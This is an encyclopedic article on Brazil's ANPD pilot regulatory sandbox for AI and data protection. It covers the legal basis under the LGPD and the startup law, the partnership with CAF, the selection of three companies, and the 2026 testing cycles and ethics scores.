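# Brazil's pilot regulatory sandbox for AI and data protection

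## The regulator, the development bank and the sandboxes they studied

Brazil's pilot regulatory sandbox for AI and data protection is a programme in which three companies had AI systems tested against data protection law and a set of ethical criteria. It is run by the national data protection regulator, the ANPD (Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados), whose first monitoring report describes it as an experimental, controlled and supervised regulatory environment. CIAAM/USP, a University of São Paulo centre for AI and machine learning, designed the test method and ran the tests. Planning began with a partnership in 2023, the ANPD picked the companies in 2025, and the tests followed in 2026. As of 10 October 2026, a third testing cycle had not yet taken place, according to *Brazil's ANPD keeps Synapse in AI sandbox despite scoring 45 of 100* (Rijo, 2026).

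The ANPD enforces the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law (Law 13.709 of 2018), and writes the regulations that fill in its details. Its first president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior, served from November 2020 to November 2026. A provisional measure of September 2025 changed the ANPD from an authority (Autoridade) into a regulatory agency (Agência), like those Brazil already had for telecommunications and electricity. Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, welcome the change as widening the regulator's capacity to enforce the law. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, is more critical of Ortunho's tenure, noting that 78 per cent of the ANPD's sanction cases were unresolved when he left and that essential regulations under the LGPD were still missing. If companies therefore hardly expect sanctions,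 a promise to withhold them in a sandbox gives those companies little reason to take part.

### What a regulatory sandbox is

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a regulator lets selected organisations test an innovation under its supervision and on agreed conditions. The term comes from software, where a sandbox is an isolated environment in which programmers can run a product without affecting anything outside it. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes para IA* (2026) describes ordinary rulemaking as linear, with a single point of consultation. A sandbox instead lets the regulator observe the technology in use before writing the rule.

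Sandboxes differ in how much law the regulator suspends during the test. The ANPD opened its public consultation with *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil* (Guedes, Moraes and colleagues, 2023), which cites a 2019 German government study. That study found three common features: a test zone with a time limit, some flexibility without immediate sanctions for imperfect compliance, and lessons for later legislation. Brazilian statute leans towards flexibility. Complementary Law 182 of 2021, the country's startup law, defines a sandbox as a set of "special simplified conditions" under which companies receive temporary authorisation to develop new business models and test experimental technology, within limits the regulator sets beforehand.

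For its pilot, the ANPD defined a sandbox differently, as a collaborative experiment between the regulator, the regulated entity and other interested parties that uses a structured method to test innovations against the regulatory framework. The definition does not mention waivers, and the consultation document adds that a sandbox need not suspend any legal provisions.

The startup law lets regulators set aside "norms under their competence" for companies in a sandbox, as Leitão (2023) noted in *Voto Nº 27/2023/DIR/NR/ANPD* when recommending the consultation to the ANPD's board. This plainly covers the ANPD's own regulations, but it is harder to read it as covering the LGPD, which Congress passed and the ANPD cannot amend.

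The regulator's lawyers found a second route in article 26 of the LINDB, the general statute on how Brazilian legal norms apply. *Parecer n. 00034/2024/GAB/PFE/ANPD/PGF/AGU* (2024), from the Advocacia-Geral da União, summarises their opinion of July 2023. Article 26 allows any public authority to make agreements with private parties, and the lawyers read it as allowing those agreements to cover the authority's powers to supervise and punish. On that reading, the ANPD could suspend sanctions inside a sandbox. The lawyers did not think it needed a dedicated regulation first, though they considered one prudent to keep the rules stable and visible.

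### The parts of the LGPD that the pilot turns on

Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are made solely by automated processing of personal data, including decisions that profile them as consumers, workers or borrowers. For example, a customer may request a review if a bank's model refuses a loan without any employee's involvement. The customer may also ask how the decision was made, and the bank must then give clear and adequate information on the criteria and procedures it used, subject to its trade secrets. If the bank withholds the information on grounds of secrecy, the ANPD may audit the system for discriminatory aspects.

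Guedes and colleagues describe several limits to the right. It applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it does not cover a system that merely advises a human official. The company owes an explanation only to someone who asks, and a person who does not know that a model made the decision is unlikely to ask. Trade secrecy also limits how much the company must disclose. Article 20 does not require a human to carry out the review, and the AI bill then before Congress, PL 2338/2023, went further on this point.

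The pilot's main theme, algorithmic transparency, grew out of these gaps. It means giving people clear, accessible information on the criteria and procedures an AI system uses. The phrase does not appear in the LGPD, but the ANPD derives it from article 20 and the law's general principle of transparency. The consultation document distinguishes it from interpretability and explainability. Interpretability is the degree to which a human can understand a given decision or an opaque model. Explainability builds on that by summarising the reasons for the system's behaviour in a form that is useful to citizens. An engineer might therefore find a credit model interpretable while an applicant it rejected still has no explanation. In 2023 the ANPD was unsure how far article 20 requires either, and it expected generative AI, which produces text or images, to make the question harder. Such systems can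 also invent false information about real people.

The LGPD also distinguishes between anonymised and pseudonymised data. Under article 5, data are anonymised when nobody can identify the person they concern using the reasonable technical means available at the time of processing. Article 12 places such data outside the law unless someone could reverse the process using only their own means or with reasonable effort. Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers so that the data can be linked to a person only with further information, which the controller keeps separately and securely (article 13). For example, a clinic pseudonymises its records when it replaces patients' names with codes and locks the list of codes in another system. The records remain personal data, so every duty in the LGPD still applies.

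Destroying the list does not necessarily make the data anonymous either, because a rare diagnosis, a birth date and a postcode together may single out one patient without any code. What counts as reasonable effort depends on cost, time and the technology of the day, so a file that was anonymous some years ago may no longer be so. The distinction matters to AI developers because truly anonymised training data, unlike pseudonymised data, would free a project from the LGPD. Rijo reported that in October 2026 controls against re-identification still had to be shown to work in the third cycle of tests.

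### The agreement with CAF

The ANPD's technology and research unit had been studying sandboxes since September 2022. According to an internal technical note, no one in the unit had ever run one, which was why the ANPD sought help from CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean (formerly Corporación Andina de Fomento). According to Rael (2023), in *Voto Nº 9/2023/DIR/JR/ANPD*, the ANPD approached CAF first. CAF then showed the ANPD its projects with Chile and Colombia and a draft work plan for Brazil.

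Rael, the director who reported on the case, recommended acceptance on 19 April 2023. ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo do Conselho Diretor Nº 08/2023* (2023) records that the other four directors had all agreed by 26 April. Ortunho and María Isabel Mejía Jaramillo, a senior executive at CAF, signed the letter of acceptance on 28 April. The official gazette, the Diário Oficial da União, published the notice, *Extrato de Carta de Aceite* (2023), on 4 May. The ANPD announced the cooperation the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted ANPD technical cooperation with Latin American Development Bank on regulatory sandbox*.

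CAF gave the ANPD consultants' time instead of the loans or grants a development bank normally provides. Wimmer (2023), in *Voto Nº 32/2023/DIR/MW/ANPD*, quotes the technical staff's description of the arrangement as a donated service that required no spending from the ANPD's budget. Neither board vote on the partnership mentions a transfer of funds to the regulator. In its English announcement of the consultation, the ANPD (2023) says CAF shared "methodologies, knowledge, and experiences" from the region.

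Under the more concrete work plan, the two teams were to settle the conditions for taking part, choose a working method, propose a legal instrument and identify the kinds of AI system to test. The plan also covered the website, analysis of the consultation responses and drafts of the call for applicants, with its forms and declarations of responsibility. CAF thus helped design the pilot, but formal decisions remained with the ANPD's board.

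The timetable was short because CAF was working under a cooperation agreement with UNESCO that ran out in October 2023, so the Brazilian partnership had to end on 31 October. The consultation material took longer than planned, so in October the board approved Wimmer's proposal to ask CAF for two more months, to 31 December 2023.

### The technical study

Alongside the partnership, the ANPD's staff wrote a technical study, *Sandbox regulatório de inteligência artificial e proteção de dados no Brasil*, with the stated purpose of showing how a data protection authority can use sandboxes to help regulate emerging technologies. Rael quotes a version dated March 2023, a month before the agreement with CAF, so the study cannot have come only from the work with CAF, as a later board vote suggests (ANPD, 2025). The board may have confused the study with the bilingual consultation document, because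 the vote gives the study that document's file number.

The study concluded that a sandbox for AI use cases was a suitable way for the ANPD to explore a new subject of regulation. As Rael summarises it, companies would get guidance from the regulator while they were still building a product, and would better understand how the law applies to their business. The ANPD would see new technology at first hand and could judge whether a company's safeguards protect people in a concrete case. It could then use what it learned to write guides for companies that had not taken part, and to make better rules.

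These expected benefits come from the study's survey of other countries' experience. Rael's summary mentions no drawbacks. Two obvious ones are the staff time a small regulator would have to spend and the risk that officials grow too close to companies they advise and may later have to punish. The board did not test the study's reasoning in depth. Leitão notes that the directors left the study unchanged because they regarded it as the technical staff's business, and used it as the basis for judging whether the project was feasible.

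### The foreign schemes

The consultation document drew five foreign examples from the study, all from data protection authorities. The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had the most mature programme and had been running experiments since 2019. Norway's Datatilsynet concentrated on responsible AI. The French authority, CNIL, had recently invited projects that use AI in public services. Singapore's regulator was running a sandbox on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let users analyse data while exposing less of it, and had taken part in a separate exercise on algorithmic transparency under the Open Loop programme. Colombia's Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio had piloted a sandbox on privacy by design and by default in AI, which means building data protection into a system from the start.

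The British and Norwegian sandboxes do not suspend data protection law. Norway applies the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives national authorities no power to suspend it for a chosen project. The ICO did assure participants that an inadvertent breach during sandbox work would not immediately lead to regulatory action. Companies mainly get the attention of the regulator's specialists while they can still change the design.

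Both schemes also started small. The ICO took ten projects out of 64 applications for a trial phase of about a year, and Datatilsynet chose four of 25 applicants for its first round in 2021. Brazil's choice of three companies therefore looks ordinary for a first attempt. A scheme this small has to reach everyone else through what it publishes, and both regulators issue an exit report when a project ends.

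NAV, Norway's state labour and welfare administration, wanted to predict which people on sick leave would stay away from work for long, so that its staff could call fewer unnecessary meetings. The sandbox project found a legal basis for using the model to support decisions, but it was much less clear whether the law allowed NAV to train the model on past users' data. Other public bodies could use the project's report to apply that distinction to their own plans. In Britain, the education technology body Jisc worked in the sandbox on a code of practice for universities that analyse student data to identify people who need support. British practice remains a model in Brazil, where Alves (2025) drew lessons from it for the research institute ITS Rio in *How to Structure an Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox*.

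CAF brought to Brasília experience it had gained in Colombia and Chile. The technical staff whom Wimmer quotes credit its team with sandbox work for both governments. The consultation document gives the title of Colombia's pilot but no results. For Chile, it cites a paper on the economy ministry's website, which does not amount to a working scheme with participants. The ministry based its idea of an AI sandbox on the German handbook. Rael also mentions the Dominican Republic, but only as a country that had signed the same type of acceptance letter with CAF. The ANPD was therefore borrowing a method whose results it had not examined, at least in its published reasoning.

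Spain, by contrast, set up its sandbox outside data protection. A royal decree of November 2023 created it under the government's digital ministry so that companies could practise meeting the duties that the EU AI Act would place on high-risk systems. The sandbox was not mainly intended to offer relief from the act, which did not yet bind anyone. The ministry selected twelve systems in 2025, and at the end of that year the Spanish authorities published practical compliance guides that drew on the exercise.

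The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others. The European Commission proposed amendments to the act in November 2025, so the timetable now in force may differ. The act is more explicit than the British or Norwegian schemes about the relief it offers companies. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fine for infringing the act. If the data protection authority helped supervise the test, the company is also protected from such fines under data protection law. It remains liable for any damage it causes to others. At the end of the test, the company receives an exit report, which the authorities may publish only if both sides agree.

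In October 2023 the ANPD consulted the public on a sandbox for algorithmic transparency in generative AI. Guedes and colleagues wrote that no sandbox anywhere had yet dealt with this combination.

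## From public consultation to three selected companies, 2023 to 2025

When the ANPD (2023) decided to consult the public, its board also set the next steps. Technical staff would assess the contributions, federal attorneys would review the project, and the board would then decide how to proceed. These steps lasted until January 2025, and the ANPD took almost six more months to publish the call for applicants.

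### What the ANPD asked and who answered

The consultation opened on 3 October 2023 on Participa + Brasil, a federal online platform, where the ANPD also included a section for contributions in English. It had 17 questions in six blocks, according to the ANPD's *Termo de Referência* (2025). The ANPD wanted to gather material for a possible AI regulation and hear from the sectors it would affect.

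Contributors originally had until 1 November to respond. On 31 October the ANPD extended the deadline to 1 December to broaden the dialogue with participating organisations and give them more time. This left CAF's consultants, who were due to finish by 31 December, little time to help analyse the responses.

The ANPD received 71 contributions. Businesses sent 35 of them, individual citizens 15, civil society organisations 10, academic institutions 6 and public bodies 5, according to LegisMap's *Ação foi mencionada em relatório sobre governança de inteligência artificial*. Businesses, which had the most to gain from a lenient sandbox, sent almost half the contributions. All but five contributions came from Brazil.

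ITS Rio, a technology institute, and UERJ Reg, an economic regulation laboratory at the law faculty of Rio de Janeiro's state university, responded jointly. Their submission, *Consulta Pública ANPD* (2023), supported sandboxes as a regulatory tool but stressed the limits of the ANPD's legal authority and the need for clear criteria. They urged the ANPD to follow the Norwegian and British models rather than the Spanish one.

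That preference fits their point about competence, since Spain's sandbox, unlike the other two, tested compliance with a general AI law. Brazil had no such law in 2023, so a sandbox like Spain's would have had the ANPD testing compliance with rules that Congress had not passed. Still, a company that expects a general AI law may learn more from practising its duties, as in Spain, than from advice on data protection alone.

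CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, paid more attention to possible problems. Its slides, *Consulta Pública da Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (2023), list clear criteria and monitoring among the challenges. Both concern how to run a sandbox more than whether to have one.

The ANPD's staff responded to the contributions in Technical Note 232/2024, which they later corrected twice. One contributor had asked the ANPD to make clear that taking part in the sandbox does not certify a company's data processing as lawful. The staff agreed, and Wimmer, the director reporting on the case, added the rule to the draft call as article 35 (Wimmer, 2024, *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD*). Without it, a startup could have presented its place in the sandbox to customers as a sign of the ANPD's approval.

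Wimmer mentions no proposal that the staff rejected, so it is hard to tell from her vote how much the consultation changed. The ANPD had consulted on generative AI, but the call also admitted other AI systems and gave generative projects extra points. Wimmer does not attribute this broader theme to the contributors.

### The legal basis

Complementary Law 182 of 2021 formally introduced sandboxes into Brazilian legislation, as Negreiros, Medeiros and Câmara note in *Sandboxes regulatórios no Brasil*. Article 11 requires a regulator that opens a sandbox to set the selection criteria, the rules covered by any suspension, and the suspension's duration and extent.

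The federal attorneys who advise the ANPD took longer than the statutory fifteen days to review the draft call, explaining that the subject was new and the file contained many long documents. They gave a favourable opinion, concluding that the ANPD can rely on the 2021 law, which gives public bodies a general authorisation to create experimental regulatory environments.

This reading is generous, because the law's definition refers to bodies with powers of "sectoral" regulation, such as those for insurance or transport, while the ANPD regulates the use of personal data in every sector. The attorneys added that modern regulators have moved away from applying statutes strictly and towards flexible solutions that they work out with companies. That is a stronger argument for having sandboxes than for a particular regulator's power to open one.

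The attorneys also maintained their 2023 view that a call for applicants was enough to govern the pilot and that the ANPD didn't need to issue a regulation first. They considered it important that the pilot would contribute to the ANPD's own rulemaking by supplying evidence for a regulatory impact analysis on AI, which was on its agenda for 2023 and 2024. The call came out after that period had ended.

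### How much relief the companies were offered

Article 27 of the draft that Wimmer put to the board required participants to comply with all of the LGPD throughout the pilot. Article 29 changed how the ANPD would respond if the tests revealed a breach.

In such a case the ANPD would use the guidance and prevention measures in its October 2021 enforcement regulation. Guidance means informing and educating companies and the people whose data they process. Prevention means working out with a company, preferably through dialogue, how to return to full compliance or avoid harm. The ANPD would not open sanction proceedings over the technology or business model under test as long as the participant observed the rules of the call and followed the ANPD's guidance promptly and in good faith.

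If a test showed a chatbot storing customers' names longer than it needed to, the ANPD would tell the company to delete the names and change the design. The company would face no proceedings if it complied, but it would lose that protection if it ignored the instruction or had concealed the storage.

The staff's version had said only that breaches would be handled through guidance and prevention. Wimmer added the explicit promise not to open sanction proceedings, arguing that it would give companies more certainty and make the sandbox more attractive. Her solution also avoids the problem of a regulator setting aside an act of Congress, because the ANPD wrote the enforcement regulation itself and can decide which of its measures to use first.

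Companies might still consider this a small concession. The ANPD can use guidance and prevention with any company it supervises, so the sandbox mostly guarantees treatment that a company might have received anyway. The promise also binds only the ANPD, and a person harmed by a test could still sue for damages. Article 25 of the draft further reduced the value of the relief by excluding tests in the market or open to the public, which are the most likely to expose a company to a sanction.

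That exclusion fits poorly with Wimmer's main authority for flexible treatment, the *Guia Referencial de Sandbox Regulatório* (2024), a guide by the federal Attorney General's Office (AGU). In a passage Wimmer quotes, the guide links the choice of a sandbox to testing innovations in a real environment with users and consumers. The ANPD's more cautious version protected the public from untested systems, but the regulator would learn less about how ordinary people understand the explanations such systems give.

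Conversely, one could object that the relief goes too far. The LGPD protects people who are not party to the agreement between the regulator and the company, and the ANPD was promising in advance not to punish breaches of it. Wimmer answers that the participants' duties remain the same and that the leniency applies for a fixed period in a controlled environment. She also cites the AGU's view that supervision in a sandbox should guide more than punish. But the AGU's guide is hardly neutral, since the attorney general writes in its preface that public lawyers should drive change rather than obstruct it.

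The objection that the relief is too small seems the stronger of the two. A company that refuses to correct a fault loses its protection, so the people in a test give up little beyond the deterrent effect of a possible fine.

Another change to the draft made article 29 more important. The staff had wanted to keep the ANPD's directors and its enforcement unit off the Sandbox Commission, which would select the participants and oversee the tests. Wimmer removed the ban in favour of what she called a more flexible model, and listed both among the preferred sources of members. Enforcement officials could then see a company's failures, which might make the company less candid unless it trusted the promise in article 29.

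### From the draft to the published call

According to the ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 1/2025* (2025), the board approved the draft by three votes to none on 6 and 7 January 2025. The ANPD published the call, Edital 2/2025, on 27 June and does not appear to have explained the gap of nearly six months.

The search for a university to support the tests probably explains part of the delay. The ANPD ran the search with the United Nations Development Programme, under a cooperation project meant to make Brazil's data protection policy more effective, and invited only public institutions. The ANPD's *Comunicado de Homologação de Seleção* (2025) confirmed on 24 March that the University of São Paulo had won with 69 of 90 points, ahead of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul with 66 and the University of Brasília with 47. The draft call allowed outside consultants to help with selection,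 training and testing, so the ANPD had reason to choose a partner before inviting companies. But it did not publish the call for another three months.

The published call kept the draft's main outline. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority launched regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a supervised environment lasting twenty months, with up to three participants. The software industry association ABES (2025), which reproduced the ANPD's announcement, gives December 2026 as the end date, only eighteen months after the call was published. The companies would have even less time because the ANPD did not choose them until October 2025.

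The pilot was meant to test techniques or business models that promote algorithmic transparency. The staff had defined this as the technical and administrative measures a company takes to comply with article 20 of the LGPD. Wimmer redefined it as the information that people receive, and the ANPD's *Formulário de Inscrição (Edital 02/2025)* (2025), the application form, repeats her wording. Her definition requires a company to give people information they can use, whereas before it could have pointed to a feature it had installed. Projects could also cover data minimisation, privacy by design, the prevention of discrimination and the rights of the people concerned, including children.

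Public and private organisations could apply if they had the technical and economic capacity to carry out the project and were not banned from bidding for or signing federal contracts. Participation was free, but the ANPD offered no money. In the ANPD's *Declaração de ciência e concordância com os termos do Edital* (2025), applicants also acknowledged that the agency would supply no technical resources, computing infrastructure or cloud environment. This favours companies that already have investors or income, which is a drawback in a scheme that gives startups priority.

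Wimmer had made applying easier in other ways. She extended the application period from 15 days to 45, which matches the window the ANPD announced, from 27 June to 10 August. She also removed a rule requiring directors and controlling shareholders to declare themselves free of certain convictions and professional bans. The staff had copied it from the insurance and land transport regulators' sandboxes and could not adequately explain its purpose here when the attorneys asked. Wimmer thought it was enough to have a search of the federal register of barred companies, proof of registration and a certificate about bankruptcy proceedings.

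The Commission judged projects on four criteria:

- they had to involve personal data and innovative AI;
- development had to be under way already;
- the project had to promote algorithmic transparency;
- it had to benefit society.

Projects earned extra points if they used generative AI or came from a public body or a startup. Applicants had to describe where they would keep personal data, whether cloud providers could see the data and whether the project used large language models. They also had to summarise the main risks to people's rights and how they planned to reduce them. The answer on transparency also had to cover bias, data minimisation and risk management, with a recommended maximum of 2,000 characters.

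The draft required selected participants to communicate with the people whose data they used, following the rules of the call and the Commission's recommendations. When a project ended, the company had to carry out a discontinuation plan and inform those people within 30 days.

Wimmer made it harder for the ANPD to end a project early. The staff's version would have let the board close the sandbox at any time. She deleted that power and required the ANPD to hear a participant before removing it on any of four listed grounds. The AGU's guide recommends that the participant also get a chance to correct its conduct.

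### Seventeen applicants for three places

Seventeen organisations applied, of which the Commission approved six. The ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital* (2025) gives their scores:

| Rank | Company | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metatext | 17.24 | Selected |
| 2 | Synapse | 16.33 | Selected |
| 3 | IA Greenworld | 14.10 | Selected |
| 4 | Prevvine | 14.00 | Approved, no place |
| 5 | Optimize TI | 10.00 | Approved, no place |
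| 6 | SIAO | 9.15 | Approved, no place |

Four more applicants failed on the merits of their projects. One of them, Dominus AI Sovereign Systems, fell short on all four items the ANPD cites from the scoring article.

The other seven were ineligible. Four of them are listed without a company registration number: AI Bank, Lacrei Saúde, Resecurity and The Precogs. All four failed under the same provision of article 9, which in the January draft dealt with the search for barred companies. The ANPD may have been unable to make that search without a number, although the list does not give the reason.

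The Ministry of Integration and Regional Development, the only government body on the list, failed on five items of article 14, which sets out the application documents. As a result, no public body took part in the pilot, even though the call gave such bodies priority. That is a loss for a project about automated decisions, because citizens often cannot switch to another provider when a government system decides against them.

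Applicants could contest a score, a disqualification or a finding that documents were missing, using the ANPD's *Formulário de Recurso* (2025). Under the draft rules, the Commission that made these decisions also heard the appeals. The ANPD had planned to publish the final list from 2 October but published it on 14 October, after the appeals, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025).

IA Greenworld was still among the three selected companies at that point, but the ANPD's first monitoring report lists the participants as Metatext, Synapse and Prevvine. The ANPD does not appear to have published a reason for the change. IA Greenworld may have withdrawn or failed to meet a later requirement, in which case its place would have gone to the next company in the ranking. This would fit the results list, which marks the fourth to sixth companies as approved but not "classified", much like a reserve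 list.

The substitution probably had little effect on the group's quality. Only 0.10 points separated Prevvine from IA Greenworld, so priority points could have decided their order. Outsiders cannot check whether they did, because the ANPD published only total scores. A second withdrawal would have had a larger effect, since Optimize TI was four points behind Prevvine.

### The training phase

The selected companies began with a training phase before the tests, which the ANPD calls *nivelamento*, or levelling. It covered regulation, AI and experimental regulatory environments, according to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2026). Brazil's contact point added that entry on 29 April 2026, and it describes the participants as only then moving into training. The entry may already have been out of date. If it was accurate, training started more than six months after the selection,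 leaving about eight months for the training, the tests and the evaluation.

The companies also needed approval for their Sandbox Plans during this phase, according to the ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem*. Each company's plan set out what the team would test and how. Approved plans were binding, so a company could not quietly drop a difficult part of its system from the tests.

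## The tests of 2026 and their results

Each company brought a product from a different field, so the university team needed a single method that could fit all three.

### The three systems

Synapse's Trajetto uses real-time data to manage passenger flow in rail transport. Rijo describes Synapse as a startup working on routing in the São Paulo metro. The ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento*, its report on the first testing cycle, lists a meeting about the image data the tests would need, so the system probably relies on pictures from stations. Those pictures would include passengers who never signed up for the system and can hardly avoid it.

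Prevvine's STAIDOC is a group of medical tools that run on large language models, which Prevvine has adapted to Brazil. A wrong answer could harm a patient, and the tools may handle health data, which the LGPD classes as sensitive and protects more strictly than most other personal data.

Metatext's Guardion.AI is a security platform designed to control other organisations' generative AI and autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human involvement. The pilot concentrated on data about bank customers that financial institutions pass to Metatext. A tool of this kind usually has to read the messages it protects, so a bank that installs it may also be letting another company see its customers' data.

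The ANPD gained experience in three sectors but had only one case in each, so it could not tell whether a problem at Prevvine, for example, was typical of medical chatbots or specific to that company.

### How a testing cycle works

The tests started from the Sandbox Plans, which the companies wrote during training with help from CIAAM/USP. According to the ANPD, each plan described the system's architecture and data flows, its main risks, the measures of success and a timetable for all six cycles. Each company also had to identify its trade secrets precisely and explain what harm disclosing them would do, so that the ANPD knew what it could publish. Because the companies defined the scope of their own tests in these plans, the Sandbox Commission had to notice if a company had left out something awkward before approving its plan.

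Each cycle from the second on begins with Phase A, the pre-test. The university team collects information on the system's design, its maturity, the other regulators with authority over it and the company's explanations to the public. It measures maturity by technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale, and rates each critical component separately. The company states a level, and the team checks it against the evidence and the conditions in which the company demonstrated the component.

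On transparency, the team looks for both a technical explanation of the system for auditors and regulators and a plainer one for users and the people whose data the system processes. The plainer explanation matters more for article 20 of the LGPD.

Phase B is the test itself. Depending on the product, the team may use simulated cases, real cases under controlled conditions, deliberate attacks on the system or synthetic data, which imitate real records without describing real people. Specialists then write opinions on whether the company's intended uses still make sense, how serious the risks are and what the company has done about them.

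The specialists place each risk on a heat map by its probability and impact. The ANPD also suggests multiplying the two to get a simple figure. The map is more useful than the product alone, because very different risks can have the same product. If the team used a scale from 1 to 5, a leak of every patient's records might get 1 for probability and 5 for impact, while a confusing menu might get 5 and 1, and both products would be 5.

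The ANPD comments on the findings, the company makes adjustments, and the participants discuss the results with the Commission at the end of the phase.

In Phase C, the post-test, the Commission and the company each record what they gained from the cycle, and the team writes a report to guide the next cycle. Companies may leave some questions unanswered. The ANPD sees these accounts of success partly as a way to attract applicants to future sandboxes, so they are worth reading with some caution. The specialists' opinions are better evidence because they must also cover negative findings and unfinished work.

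The company also updates its discontinuation plan, which covers scheduled and emergency shutdowns. The plan must include a timetable, measures to protect people's rights, arrangements for the remaining personal data and a way to verify that the company has carried them out. Prevvine's plan, for instance, should already state which records the company would delete if it left the pilot, which it would have to keep and how it would prove the deletion.

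Throughout the cycle, the team compares the company's statements with documents, technical logs and test results. It then classifies each safeguard as in place, under way, planned or unproven. If a company says it deletes conversations after 30 days but the logs contain older ones, the team records the discrepancy and may make fixing it a condition for the next cycle. This comparison is probably the most valuable part of the method, because application forms and privacy policies show a regulator only what the company chose to write.

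### Cycle 1 and the cut to Metatext's tests

The first cycle began on 18 March 2026. It consisted only of Phase A and mostly prepared for later tests, so the ANPD drew no firm conclusions about whether the systems complied with the law. For Synapse, the university set aside a computer and agreed fixed times for sending data through a private network connection. Synapse shared its main algorithms and its pseudonymisation process with the university and the ANPD in a secure environment.

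The university's legal specialists decided to attend all the engineers' meetings, since a technical difficulty can raise a legal question. At Prevvine, the team said it would need to examine more closely whether users could trace the information in an answer and whether the language suited different audiences. At Synapse, the team wanted more evidence on data governance, security and the documentation of risks.

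The project also had problems with its own procedures. Companies were emailing documents to the university coordinator, although the team wanted to keep them only on a shared platform. The team also had no protocol for composing synthetic data, which it planned to use in Metatext's tests. According to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, the ANPD published these observations on 2 July, about ten weeks after the last meeting of the cycle.

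Metatext started later than the others because it first had to renegotiate its Sandbox Plan. The ANPD says it reduced the scope to make the company's participation feasible, but does not say what the obstacle was. The plan was binding, but the parties could evidently agree to change it.

The reduced tests examined how transparent Guardion.AI is and whether the bank customers' data that reach Metatext are anonymous and stay so during processing. The second question is difficult because the banks send unstructured data, such as free text. Software can easily remove a taxpayer number from a labelled field, but it is much harder to detect an identifying detail in a message, such as a customer's mention that she is the only dentist in her town.

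The cut left tests of transparency and anonymisation, which would not establish how well Guardion.AI stops an attack on an AI agent, even though Metatext sells it as a security product. By the end of the first cycle, the university team was still working out how to test the product at all and had asked for more information on its architecture and data handling.

### HarpIA and the medical prompts

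For STAIDOC, the team chose HarpIA, an open-source platform that University of São Paulo researchers built to evaluate systems based on large language models. Its HarpIA Lab module runs automatic tests against benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Its HarpIA Survey module organises human evaluation inside the teaching platform Moodle, where evaluators chat with a model and answer preset questions about its replies.

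HarpIA Survey stores the prompts, the replies, the evaluators' judgements and the context of the conversation, so a later reviewer can find the turn where a long conversation went wrong or check whether an evaluator's judgement was reasonable. Connecting HarpIA Survey to STAIDOC took three rounds of adjustments.

In the second cycle, five health professionals from different parts of Brazil were to write 30 prompts each and assess the answers. To keep the results comparable, the ANPD barred companies from changing the model, its instructions or its interface during a round of HarpIA tests. If a change was unavoidable, the company had to give notice and justify it, and the team might then repeat the affected tests.

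This design is well suited to finding common faults. Doctors ask questions that engineers may not think of, and professionals from different regions may describe the same complaint in different words. But 150 prompts are few for estimating how often rare, dangerous errors occur. If STAIDOC gave a dangerous answer to one in every hundred such prompts, the chance of seeing none in 150 independent prompts would be about 22 per cent (0.99¹⁵⁰). Finding no dangerous answers would therefore be encouraging, but it would not show that the system was safe for thousands of patients.

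The questionnaire is another weak point. According to the ANPD's list of meetings, Prevvine's own team would write it and present it to the university. The questions determine which faults the evaluators look for, and a company has little reason to direct them to its weakest areas. Prevvine's help does make sense, since it knows its product best.

### A score out of 100

The team applied one ethical framework to all three companies, based on UNESCO's recommendations on the ethics of AI. The ANPD gives two reasons for the choice: the framework does not depend on a particular technology, and Brazil already uses UNESCO's principles in its own documents. João Pita Costa, a consultant from IRCAI, a UNESCO-affiliated AI centre in Slovenia, helped adapt it to the companies. Rijo lists the seven axes and their weights:

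| Axis | Points |
|---|---|
| Human dignity and fundamental rights | 20 |
| Governance and clear accountability | 15 |
| Impact assessment | 15 |
| Fairness, non-discrimination and algorithmic bias | 15 |
| Transparency, explainability and communication | 15 |
| Technical security and robustness | 10 |
| Proportionality and necessity | 10 |

The stated minimum for continuing in the pilot is 50 points. In the first cycle, each company assessed itself using its own evidence. From the second cycle on, a specialist checked the company's answers against documents, interviews and its Sandbox Plan.

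A single total is easy to compare from one cycle to the next, but it can hide a serious fault. A system with no points for security and robustness could still reach 90. Data protection has no axis of its own, although the pilot covers both AI and data protection. Several axes touch on it, most obviously those on rights and proportionality, but a company could score above 50 while breaching the LGPD, so the score cannot replace a legal assessment.

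The framework also translates the total into four maturity bands linked to the TRL, starting with basic research. That link is questionable because an early prototype with careful safeguards can treat people more fairly than a technically mature product that has been on the market for years.

### What changed in cycle 2

The results that follow are from the second cycle, and they include neither Metatext's score nor the findings of the health professionals' tests.

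Prevvine had given itself 89 points, near the top of the scale. According to Rijo, the university's reviewers applied the framework and gave the company 60, ten points above the minimum.

Prevvine's score may have fallen because its records were poor rather than because it had exaggerated, since the pilot counts a safeguard as proven only if the company can supply evidence for it. The distinction matters to a regulator because a company with good practices and poor records needs to improve its documentation, while one that exaggerated needs to change its product. In either case, the self-assessment was a poor guide to what Prevvine could demonstrate. Any scheme that lets AI developers certify themselves risks the same problem, although one company's results cannot show how large the gap usually is.

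The size of the fall may also depend partly on the graders. With one specialist reviewing a company's answers, nobody can tell how much of the score reflects the product and how much reflects that person's strictness. Two specialists could grade the same evidence independently and compare their totals. If they often differed by five or ten points, a company close to the pass mark of 50 could pass or fail depending on who graded it.

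Synapse scored 45, five points below the minimum, and the ANPD let it continue on conditions. One could object that a minimum loses its force if a company can miss it and stay. The companies may conclude that no score would lead to their removal, particularly since the pilot would lose a third of its participants if one left.

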